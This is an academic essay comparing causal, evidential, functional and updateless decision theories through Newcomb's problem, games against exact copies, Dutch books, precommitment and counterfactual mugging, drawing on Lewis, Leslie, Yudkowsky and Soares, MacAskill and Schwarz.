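Lewis's excuse doesn't work here. Someone who declines gets nothing whatever the seller predicted, so a favourable prediction can't explain her better result. If the seller predicted that she would decline, both of the boxes she turned down were full.

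In the second version, the seller predicts on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer could decline both offers and lose nothing. But a causal theorist knows on Monday that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. A set of choices that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

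She changes her estimate because, as Gallow explains, an agent following causal theory ignores what her present options indicate about things beyond her control but considers what her future options indicate about them. On Monday, she treats Tuesday's purchase as another event to predict. Even an evidential theorist would pay the $0.20 if she expected to follow causal theory on Tuesday.

### How causal theorists can reply

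A causal theorist might deny that the seller could predict her, but the seller doesn't need much accuracy. Suppose the seller guesses the buyer's choice with only 55% accuracy and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. A causal theorist still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, so she buys it and loses about five cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Neal, who defends two-boxing, also argues that predictions good enough to make the two theories conflict are feasible.

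Tossing a coin would help if the seller couldn't predict how it landed, because the buyer would then find $3 at least half the time. But standard causal theory never requires her to toss one, and at most permits it when the boxes seem equally good. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw the buyer toss a coin. Buying at random would then be worse than declining, and the causal theorist would go back to choosing a box without the coin.

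James Joyce's account of deliberation suggests another defence. He holds that an agent in such a case should deliberate until the options look equally good, then pick one without further reasoning. Gallow tests this with an example involving two vials. A predictor that is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one it expected you to drink, and for a small fee you can let an unpredictable coin choose. On Joyce's theory, you should pay the fee if you would otherwise pick a vial later, but not if you are choosing among the two vials and the coin now. Gallow can't see why, since in both cases you pick after deliberation ends and your pick is 60% likely to kill you. The same doubt applies to a buyer who would pay on Monday to avoid picking a box but is content to pick one on Tuesday.

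Some causal theorists would say that disagreement between Monday and Tuesday is harmless. A causal theorist would pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor scans her brain, but afterwards she takes both. An evidential theorist does the same with transparent boxes, paying to commit herself before she looks inside and taking both once she has looked. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept such reversals because the first agent has lost her influence over the prediction in the meantime, and the second has learned what is in the boxes. Nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday.

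### Is losing money a neutral test?

Calling the offer an *expected* loss isn't neutral at the moment of choice, because the figure of −$0.25 uses probabilities conditional on the purchase, while the buyer's own calculation shows a profit. But she accepts the figure on Monday, and again once she has paid. Because the argument relies on her own judgment, it doesn't beg the question as the argument from expected returns does. To resist it, she has to explain why the estimate she trusts before and after choosing shouldn't guide her while she chooses. She can answer that she can't influence the boxes, but that was equally true on Monday.

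The certain loss of $0.20 avoids the dispute about expectations, since everyone prefers losing nothing. But evidential theorists face avoidable losses too. Wells's evidential theorist pays $2,000 not to look at a light that she could have looked at and ignored, and Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against evidential theorists in 2015. If every avoidable loss is proof of irrationality, then both theories recommend irrational choices.

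The offer also doesn't show that two-boxing is a mistake. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a way to decline it without giving up dominance. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which B₁ is probably empty and one on which B₂ is, and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Both purchases then look like losses, so she buys neither. She can still two-box and keep the token, because each of these choices is better than its alternative on every set of probabilities and therefore has the better worst case.

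The offer also works without a predictor. Suppose two exact copies each receive a pair of numbered boxes, and the organiser puts $3 in each of a player's boxes only if the other player doesn't buy the box with the same number. Neither opens a box until both have chosen. Each copy reasons as the buyer did, so both buy the same box and each loses her dollar. If this is a reason to abandon causal theory, it applies to copies and predictors alike. If the right response is to judge options by their worst case, one should decline both offers, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and keep one's token in the game against a copy.

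## Does correlation or logical dependence draw a better line?

A causal theorist ignores the match between her move and her copy's because neither causes the other. Someone who finds this too strict could rely on any dependable match, or only on matches with the right kind of explanation. Leslie's account of quasi-causation and functional decision theory are both attempts to define the right kind. Either might draw a line between the copy and the predictor.

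### Leslie's symmetrical universe

In Leslie's story, a traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical, and the flesh belongs to his double, a perfect replica except that left and right are reversed. The universe must also be deterministic, or the double couldn't keep matching the traveller's movements exactly. If the traveller kills a bird with a stone, the double kills another bird at the same moment.

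The traveller doesn't throw both stones. If he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he fears the other snake that must be behind him, and each man runs because of his own fear. But by deciding to throw, the traveller makes it certain that his double will throw. Leslie calls this quasi-causation, as in the case of the prisoner and his replica. He insists that it is more than a feeling of confidence, because it is also true that if the traveller threw, his double would too.

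Quasi-causation works in both directions, so the double also quasi-causes the traveller's throw. It comes in degrees. It can also run backwards in time, since a man's choice can quasi-cause the earlier choice of a computer model that develops faster than he does.

Leslie doesn't treat every correlation as quasi-causation. If one man swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another swallows twenty hoping to die, their acts match, but not because the men are alike, so neither man quasi-causes the other's act. As his treatment of smoking showed, Leslie also denies that people can quasi-cause the causes of their matching behaviour, such as shared genes.

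This exclusion is hard to derive from Leslie's initial test. The double's throw has causes in his brain and, further back, in his genes. If he had thrown when in fact he didn't, and no law of nature had been broken, some of those causes would have been different too. The traveller's throw would then ensure those causes as well as the double's throw. Leslie could instead suppose that the causes stay the same and a small miracle makes the traveller throw. But then he needs a second miracle in the double's brain, and has to explain why he may add that miracle but not change the double's genes.

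Leslie's remarks suggest a better basis for the exclusion. He says that a man's "developments" quasi-cause his model's developments, which pairs each stage of one life with the same stage of the other. A decision corresponds to the replica's decision, not to its genes. The agent may then count on the replica's decision and on anything it causes, such as an empty box, but not on anything earlier. This general rule gives Leslie's verdicts on both smoking and Newcomb's problem. But it doesn't explain why the agent should ignore the other stages when her choice is equally good evidence about them. Functional decision theory offers an explanation, which is that the two decisions are the same answer to the same question, while a gene isn't an answer to it.

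### Choosing the output of a procedure

In 2010, Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if she were determining the result of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed this into functional decision theory, which treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. In their preferred version, the function outputs a whole policy, but this makes no difference in the two games compared here because the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses.

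Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6,288 and 1,048 and one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. The calculators needn't have a common origin, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. By contrast, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

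They call the first relation subjunctive dependence. When two things compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function's output. Causal dependence also counts, as when a clerk writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows, but a mere correlation doesn't. Levinstein and Soares later used the same notion to present the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (The Journal of Philosophy, 2020).

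In the token trade, a functional theorist first asks what else runs or models her procedure, and finds that her copy does. She then supposes that the procedure outputs "give", changes both moves to match, and holds everything else fixed. She would get $200. If the output were "keep", both players would keep and she would get $100, so she gives. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of her procedure, so changing the supposed output changes both her choice and the forecast. She would get $1,000,000 if the output were "one box" and $1,000 if it were "both boxes", so she takes one box.

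These sums assume a perfect match. More generally, let s be the probability that the other player's move, or the forecast, follows the output of a functional theorist's procedure. With probability 1 − s, her output doesn't affect it. Giving is then better by $200 × s − $100 and taking one box by $1,000,000 × s − $1,000, so she gives if s is above 50% and takes one box if it is above 0.1%. A causal theorist uses the same formulas when she suspects that a copy is imitating her or that a predictor is spying on her, but takes s to be the probability of causal influence. This fits the proposal by MacDermott and colleagues to treat functional theory as a kind of causal theory with a logical notion of causation.

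The formulas depend on s and not on reliability, which makes functional decision theory different from evidential decision theory. A match can be very reliable even if s is zero.

### Three predictors

Three hypothetical predictors are each right 90% of the time, whichever option people choose. The first runs a working simulation of the agent facing the boxes, the second scans her brain, and the third goes by her home town. Everyone comes from one of two equally large towns, Easton and Weston. In Easton, 90% of people take one box, while in Weston, 90% take both. The third predictor therefore fills the opaque box for anyone from Easton and leaves it empty for anyone from Weston.

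If only reliability mattered, one-boxing would be worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 with each of the three predictors. But an evidential theorist uses everything she knows, and people usually know where they come from. If she knows both her home town and how the predictor works, her choice is no evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both boxes, as she would in Bluecomb if she knew her eye colour. Her choice is evidence only if she lacks some of this information. If she doesn't know that the predictor went by home towns, for example, her choice still indicates which group she belongs to, and she should take one box.

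When the predictor simulates her whole deliberation, self-knowledge doesn't remove the evidence, for the same reason that the tickle defence didn't.

A functional theorist two-boxes against the third predictor even if she doesn't know how it makes its predictions, as long as she is sure it doesn't model her. Her birthplace doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure, so she treats both it and the contents of the box as fixed.

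The brain scanner could fall on either side of the line. If a computer uses the scan to work out how her deliberation will go, it is a simulator with better data. Yudkowsky and Soares count even notes on scratch paper as a model, as long as the predictor bases the forecast on them. But the scanner might only check for a pattern of brain activity that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. The pattern would then be a trait like a home town, except that it is inside her head and she probably doesn't know whether she has it.

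| How the match comes about | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Keep | Give | Give |
| Simulation | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Brain scan used to work out her deliberation | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Brain scan for a pattern she can't detect | Take both boxes | Take one box | Probably take both boxes |
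| Home town, when she doesn't know that it matters | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take both boxes |
| Home town, when she knows how the predictor works | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take both boxes |

A functional theorist can therefore give her token to an exact copy and take both boxes when the predictor relies on home towns. She follows one rule in both cases, and it wasn't made up to produce these verdicts. But under the same rule, she should take one box when the predictor simulates her, and keep her token when she plays a stranger who matches her 90% of the time only because both come from Easton. The rule therefore divides both Newcomb problems and mirror games according to what makes the prediction, or the other player's choice, match hers.

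To give to her copy but take both boxes on these grounds, she must also be almost certain that the predictor has not modelled her. The usual story mentions the predictor's excellent record but not its method. Since she should take one box whenever s is above 0.1%, even a slight suspicion that the predictor has modelled her is enough to change her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument that gives some independent support for distinguishing predictors in this way. Someone offers a causal theorist two binding commitments. The first is to take one box, and she can make it before the prediction. The second is to give up smoking, and she can make it before a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer has done its damage. She would make the first and refuse the second, because only the first would improve her prospects. The same test separates the simulator from the predictor who uses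 home towns. A commitment to take one box would change what a later simulation did, but it wouldn't change where she was born. A causal theorist therefore recognises the difference in advance, although she thinks it no longer matters once the simulation has run.

### Has the theory given up its best argument?

The philosopher William MacAskill considers this sort of case a serious problem for functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In one example, Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. In another, the predictor paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will find it hard to leave behind. Neither predictor runs anything like her algorithm. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that functional decision theory would therefore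 recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems. Yet the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

If the agents don't know that the predictor goes by home towns, one-boxers still average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A functional theorist who takes both boxes has to explain why this argument from winnings doesn't give her a reason to take only one. She can say that the million was only ever there for people from Easton, and that nobody from Weston could have got it by leaving the thousand. That is a good answer, but Lewis gives the same answer to one-boxers in the original problem. Functional theorists reject it when the predictor runs a simulation, so they need to explain why it works only when the predictor goes by home towns.

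Their reason is that if the agent's procedure had produced a different output, the simulation's result would also have been different, but her birthplace would have been the same. Several readers who replied to MacAskill were willing to two-box against the predictor who uses nationality. One of them pointed out that an Englishman has no chance of getting the million, so he may as well take the thousand.

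Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories of this kind, thinks the boundary may be less sharp. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, he imagines a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, those readers might have done the same, slightly changing the statistics the predictor used. But the change might well be too small to affect the forecast. For example, if the predictor only considers what most people from a town do, a 90% majority would still be a majority after a tenth of the town switched. Leslie could say something similar, since a person from Easton resembles her neighbours and so quasi-causes their behaviour to some extent. On both views, the effect depends on how many people in the predictor's records resemble the chooser in the way that produced her choice.

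### When do two things run the same computation?

A line based on computation requires a fact about which things compute what, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then flips the answer's sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and only write the results differently. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the calculators themselves determines which description is correct. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then depend on how someone chose to read the predictor's symbols, and so would the advice to take one box.

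A defender of the mixed pattern might use this to justify relying on duplicates made of flesh while ignoring simulations. An exact copy has a brain just like the player's, so any way of reading her brain as running a procedure applies equally to the copy's, whereas a simulation made of bits or beads needs a translation. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor's machinery supplies the translation. If a bead on the left makes the machine fill the box, then a bead on the left stands for taking one box in the only respect that affects the player's winnings. One reader who replied to MacAskill makes a similar point about a simulation that answers in French. Its "une boîte" corresponds to the player's "one box", and she can ignore differences such as how much power the two use.

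MacAskill also worries that too many things would count as running the agent's algorithm. On most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of a calculation. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes also needs an account of when something runs a given computation. But the fact that other people need such an account doesn't show that anyone can provide one.

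A defender could at least require a mapping to work for many inputs. Once we reverse the foreign calculator's signs, it agrees with an ordinary calculator on every sum. A stretch of economic history that happened to fit one of the agent's decisions would probably fail to fit the next. This requirement would exclude many accidental matches but keep exact copies and good simulations.

### How alike must a copy be?

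Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence without removing it, just as a cosmic ray might occasionally cause an error in one of the calculators. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to make the same move 90% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Their payoffs are proportional to those of the token trade, where at those odds giving would be worth $180 and keeping $120.

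But an opponent can match the player 90% of the time for different reasons. Leslie describes two computers that each model him wrongly 8% of the time, one because its voltage is unsteady and the other because its model is crude. He sees no significant difference between them for someone deciding what to do, and an evidential theorist would agree. A functional theorist has to be more careful, because the first computer runs Leslie's procedure with occasional errors from the power supply, while the second may run a simpler procedure that usually reaches the same answer. If Leslie's procedure had reached a different answer, the simpler one's answer might not have changed. In that case s is low for the second computer, even though its record is as good as the first's.

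This affects copies as well as predictors. A friend who nearly always does what the player does, but for her own reasons, is like the crude model. A duplicate who sometimes presses the wrong button is like the computer with unsteady voltage. A functional theorist could give her token to the duplicate but keep it when playing against the friend.

MacAskill argues that any such line produces implausible jumps. Suppose a physical state of the agent makes her likely to take one box and also, by some mechanical route, puts money in the opaque box. A functional theorist takes both boxes, since the state is like the smoking lesion. Now suppose the route goes through a person, who looks at the state, sees that it will lead the agent to take one box, and puts the money in. This person is making a prediction, so presumably the agent should take one box. But we can imagine a series of people who understand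 less and less of what they are doing, until the last is just part of the mechanism. Somewhere in this series the right choice has to change, although neighbouring cases hardly differ.

In the comments on MacAskill's post, a reader who had helped edit Levinstein and Soares's paper replied that the best choice often changes abruptly. If a hotel gradually raises its price, at some point one more cent means a guest should switch to the hotel next door. This is true, but at that point the guest loses almost nothing by staying at the wrong hotel. MacAskill's series is only like this if s changes gradually. If s rises smoothly from zero, the functional theorist switches to one box at 0.1%, where both options are equally good. If something either runs her algorithm or doesn't, s could go from 0 to 0.9 in a single step, which would change the advantage of one-boxing from minus $1,000 to $899,000,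 and the hotel comparison wouldn't make that jump any less strange.

The theory therefore needs degrees of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside how an agent identifies these dependencies, and assume only that she changes everything that depends on her output and nothing else. That assumption is enough for an exact copy or a perfect simulation, but not for a person who grew up in the same house as the player or a predictor with a rough theory of how she thinks.

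### Supposing that a fixed computation gives a different output

If a function outputs "keep" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 and 1,048 necessarily add up to 7,336. To compare her options, the player still has to suppose that it outputs "give". Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there is no good account of what would be true on an impossible supposition. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, everything follows from supposing that the function has a different output, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. MacAskill reaches a similar result by imagining the nearest world in which the sum comes out differently. Because physics depends on mathematics, he expects that world to lack atoms rather than to contain a different forecast.

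Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the main drawback of their theory compared with causal theory is that it lacks an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, but they consider this a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent doesn't need to handle every impossible supposition, only to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure had a different output, and people are fairly good at thinking about others who are predicting them. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) objects that the theory is too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

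A player who is still deliberating doesn't know what her procedure will output, just as nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true. She can suppose that it outputs "give" and ask what else is likely if it does. But this is close to what an evidential theorist does. Demski reports that the best available method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims has so far produced only a conditional of this evidential kind. If the player uses it, learning that her procedure outputs "one box" gives her evidence about her copy and about a simulation, but possibly also about her home town. The supposition is then easy to understand, but it no longer separates a predictor who simulates her from one who uses home towns.

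Schwarz raises another difficulty that bears directly on the mixed pattern. Suppose a player's function actually outputs "keep" in the token trade and "both boxes" in Newcomb's problem. When she supposes that it outputs "give" in the trade instead, it is unclear whether she may hold its output in Newcomb's problem fixed. If she may not, she might give her token partly because of what her function would then do about the boxes. If she may, the theory needs a rule for changing one output of a function while holding the others fixed, and arithmetic provides no obvious model for that.

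Defenders of functional theory say that causal theorists have the same problem, because a causal theorist imagines her physical act changing while her decision function keeps its old output, which is also impossible. Schwarz disagrees, since a causal theorist considering one box can imagine that her decision function outputs "one box" and leave the forecast unchanged. Determinism still raises the question of whether to hold the past or the laws fixed, but changing either doesn't require changing any mathematics.

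Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossible supposition that a function has a different output. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice in this situation, which is possible because people who make either choice could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, and reply that this is no easier. The predictor modelled the function she actually has, so to preserve the match, she must also imagine that the predictor modelled the different one.

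Whether she may imagine that depends on how far back the change goes. If she had become a different kind of person before the predictor examined her, the simulation would have been different, but a later change would have left it the same. Likewise, a change before the copying would have affected both players, while a later one would have affected only her. Her home town stays the same in either case, provided she is born before she becomes any particular kind of person. Schwarz's supposition can therefore separate the simulator from the predictor who uses home towns, and it doesn't require her to imagine impossible mathematics. But an agent who imagines the earlier change for her copy and the later one for the simulator has given no reason for treating the two cases differently.

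## Does it matter when the agent settles what to do?

So far the agent has mostly decided what to do after the predictor examined her or the organiser copied her. If she decides earlier, the causal calculation changes, because her plan can then influence the prediction or the copy's move. The timing rule compared when the prediction was made with when she acted, whereas the causal calculation depends on whether she decided before or after the examination or copying.

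### Committing on Monday

Suppose a causal theorist learns on Monday that on Wednesday she will choose between the boxes and play the token trade against a copy of herself. On Monday she can take a pill that makes her carry out whatever plan she picks. She knows whether the predictor examines her on Sunday or Tuesday, and whether the organiser copies her on Sunday or Tuesday. Reliability is 99%, as before.

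An examination on Tuesday will detect the effects of the pill, so the evidential theorist's plan influences what goes into the box. Her earlier figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, are then causal values too. If the examination was on Sunday, no plan can change the forecast, and planning to take one box just leaves her $1,000 worse off.

The same holds for the tokens. A copy made on Tuesday inherits her plan, so the earlier figures of $198 for giving and $102 for keeping still apply. But if the copy was made on Sunday, it is already in another room, perhaps with a pill of its own, and her plan has no effect on it.

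| | On Sunday | On Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor examines her | Planning to take one box loses $1,000 | Planning to take one box gains $979,000 |
| The organiser copies her | Planning to give loses $100 | Planning to give gains $96 |

Soares and Fallenstein describe the same reversal in a program that can rewrite itself once before it is copied and once after. If it follows causal theory, it will use the first chance to make itself cooperate. If it misses the first chance, it will decline the second, even though its copy has the same chance and will make the same choice. In general, a causal theorist who can redesign herself on Monday will become someone who does well in Newcomb problems that begin after Monday and badly in those that began before. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the successor she would design.

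If a causal theorist makes her plan on Monday, after the predictor examined her on Sunday but before the organiser copies her on Tuesday, she should plan to take both boxes and give her token. Causal theory fully supports the mixed pattern here. But if the organiser copied her on Sunday and the predictor will examine her on Tuesday, she should plan to take one box and keep her token. Causal theory therefore separates the cases by whether the examination or copying comes before or after she makes her plan, not by which game she is playing.

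The way people tell the two stories may therefore explain some of the mixed pattern's appeal. On Minding Our Way, Soares introduces the mirror token trade by saying that he first clones you and then makes you play. A reader hears this before the cloning, when she can still resolve to give her token and her copy would inherit the resolution. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has usually made the prediction before the story begins. If someone said instead "we copied you last night" and "a predictor will examine you tomorrow", a causal theorist would want to commit to taking one box but would see no point in committing to give the token.

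How the pill works also matters. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things that philosophers call binding oneself. An agent may have an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan, such as a contract under which a machine takes one box for her, or she may have extra willpower and do whatever she planned. Meacham notes that willpower alone doesn't help someone who always follows decision theory. On Wednesday, a causal theorist who has only willpower would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so if she sticks to her plan to take one, she is no longer following causal theory. The pill must either remove her choice or change how she decides.

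### Is the date a reason or an accident?

A causal theorist can compare the timing of her commitment to the timing of a vaccination. A vaccine given on Monday may protect someone from an exposure on Tuesday, but it can't undo one on Sunday, and nobody thinks this distinction is arbitrary.

The comparison justifies what she does on Monday, but it gives her no reason on Wednesday to treat the games differently. If she is still free to choose then, she should, by causal theory, take both boxes and keep her token, whenever the examination and the copying took place. So a defender of the mixed pattern can't just say that copying usually comes later than prediction. The agent must also have committed herself between the two. Someone who first hears of the games after both the examination and the copying has made no such commitment.

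Which examinations the agent's plan covers also depends on when she happened to hear about the games. If she had heard on Saturday, her plan would have covered Sunday's examination too, even though her values, the prizes and the predictor's method would all have been the same. Soares and Fallenstein object to causal theory because what it counts as best by the same preferences changes as more events pass beyond the agent's influence. An evidential theorist wouldn't treat Sunday's examination differently from later ones. If it was good enough to foresee how she would use the pill, then committing herself to one box is evidence that the box is full.

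Soares and Fallenstein argue that this accident can be expensive. In their example, a researcher has obtained the original code of a program that trades shares, and is considering releasing a virus that will cost the two of them $150 million each unless the program pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. Before the release, the program can rewrite itself so that it never pays. It would do better to rewrite itself, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would then not release the virus. But a program that follows causal theory treats the researcher's forecast as fixed by the old code. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing to pay turns a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. So the program does not rewrite itself, and it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

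One way to defend causal theory is to blame the agent's circumstances, as Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. She would avoid the loss if she could bind herself to stop after some finite number. They argue that the example shows that being able to bind oneself is useful, and that it doesn't count against ordinary decision theory.

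Meacham turns this into a general principle: if a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. The principle would weaken the argument from winnings, since a causal theorist who had been able to bind herself before the examination would have won the million too. Meacham thinks we should reject it. He finds the same problems in it as in an earlier attempt to excuse theories by appeal to mixed acts, in which the agent lets chance pick her option. In any case, most people who face a choice can't bind themselves, and telling them that they would have done well with a pill doesn't help them decide.

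### Following the best policy without a commitment

Updateless decision theory makes the pill unnecessary. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A policy, in this theory, is a complete rule that says what to do for each thing one might observe. The agent finds the policy that looks best by the probabilities she had before her observations, and then does what it prescribes for what she has in fact observed. The value of a policy is

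Σ Pr(outcome | her procedure follows the policy) × V(outcome),

where Pr stands for those earlier probabilities.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the theory to two ideas. One is to choose policies instead of single acts. The other, which it shares with functional decision theory, is to treat the choice as fixing the output of the agent's procedure. The first idea alone isn't enough, since a causal theorist who chose policies would still pay the researcher who has the stolen code. If she uses both ideas, the agent in the dated example takes one box and gives her token for every combination of dates, whether or not she took the pill.

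This becomes harder to accept if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in one box if it forecasts that she will take only that box on seeing it full. At 99% reliability, her four possible policies have the following values.

| If the million is there | If it isn't | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
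| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Suppose the agent walks in and sees the million. Under updateless theory, she should leave the thousand, although she can see that taking it would make her $1,000 richer. Causal and evidential theorists tell her to take it. Their advice follows from what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows exactly what each of her options would bring should choose the best one.

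The copy game has a similar version. Suppose a coin toss decides which player moves first, and the second player sees the first one's move. If her copy has given its token, the second player gets $300 by keeping hers or $200 by giving it. Causal and evidential theorists keep the token. Before the toss, however, a policy of giving in both roles was worth $200, while giving when first and keeping when second was worth only $150, the average of $0 and $300. An updateless theorist therefore gives, even after seeing that her copy gave. In both games, then, looking first changes an evidential theorist's answer but not an updateless theorist's.

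Counterfactual mugging goes one step further. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it forecast that she would have paid on tails. With a perfect forecast, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the money. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, causal and evidential theorists refuse at this point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. An updateless theorist pays.

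The agent who leaves the thousand beside a visible million can say that she has the million because she is someone who would leave the thousand. The agent who pays $100 after tails gains nothing from her policy. It would have won her a prize if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it didn't. A defender can reply that she would have been glad of the policy after heads, and that she couldn't have won the prize then without being disposed to pay after tails. This is a good reason to want the policy before the toss, but the other theorists deny that it is also a reason to hand over the money afterwards.

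The theory also has to say which earlier standpoint counts. To get the described result in counterfactual mugging, the agent has to evaluate her policies knowing the predictor's rules but not how the coin landed. She may never have been in that position, since she may have learned both in one conversation. If she goes back to before she had heard of this predictor, she has to consider what other predictors might do. Schwarz describes a variant he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives the million to people it believes are disposed to take two boxes. Suppose this demon looks at how people would act in the original problem, and that from her early standpoint the agent thought she was equally likely to meet either predictor. If both are perfect, either disposition wins one predictor's million and loses the other's, but being a two-boxer also brings an extra $1,000 in the original problem,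 so it is worth $500 more on average. An updateless theorist who started from there would take both boxes. A defender can answer that nobody has reason to think the two predictors equally likely. That may be right, but the one-boxing verdict then depends on a view about which predictors there are, as well as on the problem the agent faces.

Some researchers have tried to derive similar policies from causal theory itself. As the discussion of counterfeit winnings showed, an agent who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation can have a causal reason to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this to Newcomb-like problems in general. They look for reasonable beliefs about where one is, or which instance of oneself one is, that would lead a causal theorist to follow the policy that is best in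 advance. One of their approaches requires no simulations. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policies causal theory then allows include the best ones, though it may also allow worse ones.

### The present act and the whole plan

Many philosophers think updateless theory answers the wrong question. They say a theory of rational choice should evaluate the act the agent can perform now, and that whether it is good to be a certain kind of person is a separate question. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says it is rational to take both transparent boxes, while granting that nearly everyone who irrationally takes only one leaves with a million. These claims are consistent, just as a bad temper might protect a shopkeeper from thieves without making any of his outbursts sensible. Similarly, a causal theorist can think it rational to take the pill on Monday and irrational to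 do what it makes her do on Wednesday.

This objection does not support the mixed pattern. If only the present act counts, a player whose copy already exists can't appeal to the policy she would have liked to pass on to it. She has to evaluate giving her token the same way she evaluates taking one box.

Arif Ahmed has tried to show that two-boxers can't confine their reasoning to single acts. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports that the case for two-boxing seems to rest on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which causal theory appears to violate. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to escape Tuesday's offer illustrates this, because declining both offers would have cost her nothing.

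Even if Ahmed is right, the principle for sequences doesn't go as far as updateless theory. In the dated example, if the examination is on Tuesday, the principle gives the agent a reason to plan on Monday to take one box and then to carry out that plan. If the examination was on Sunday, any sequence of choices still open to her on Monday earns her $1,000 more if it ends with her taking both boxes. Under the principle, then, whether she has a reason to take one box still depends on whether the examination comes before or after Monday.

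One could instead drop the claim that decision theory requires the agent to follow the policy. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats such choices as something like cooperating with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This makes paying after tails look less absurd, since people do keep promises when it no longer suits them. But the agent may never have promised anything, in which case she has to honour an agreement that an earlier self would have wanted. She also has to choose which earlier self to honour. If she was examined on Sunday, her Saturday self would have wanted her to take one box, but her Monday self would not have wanted this if she followed causal theory.

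Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing by appealing to stability over time. In their version, an oracle interviews the players before the game and then forecasts their choices with 99% accuracy. They argue that a decision is rational only if it fits the agent's other beliefs, desires and intentions, which in a rational person cohere over time. Since those same states shape both the forecast and the choice, a player can't treat her choice as independent of what is in the box. They deny that someone who took one box and won the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both.

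They compare the decision to a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. An injured golfer might reason that she should swing hard and then stop, because by then the shot is already good or bad and following through can only hurt her shoulder. If she plays this way, she will hit one bad shot after another.

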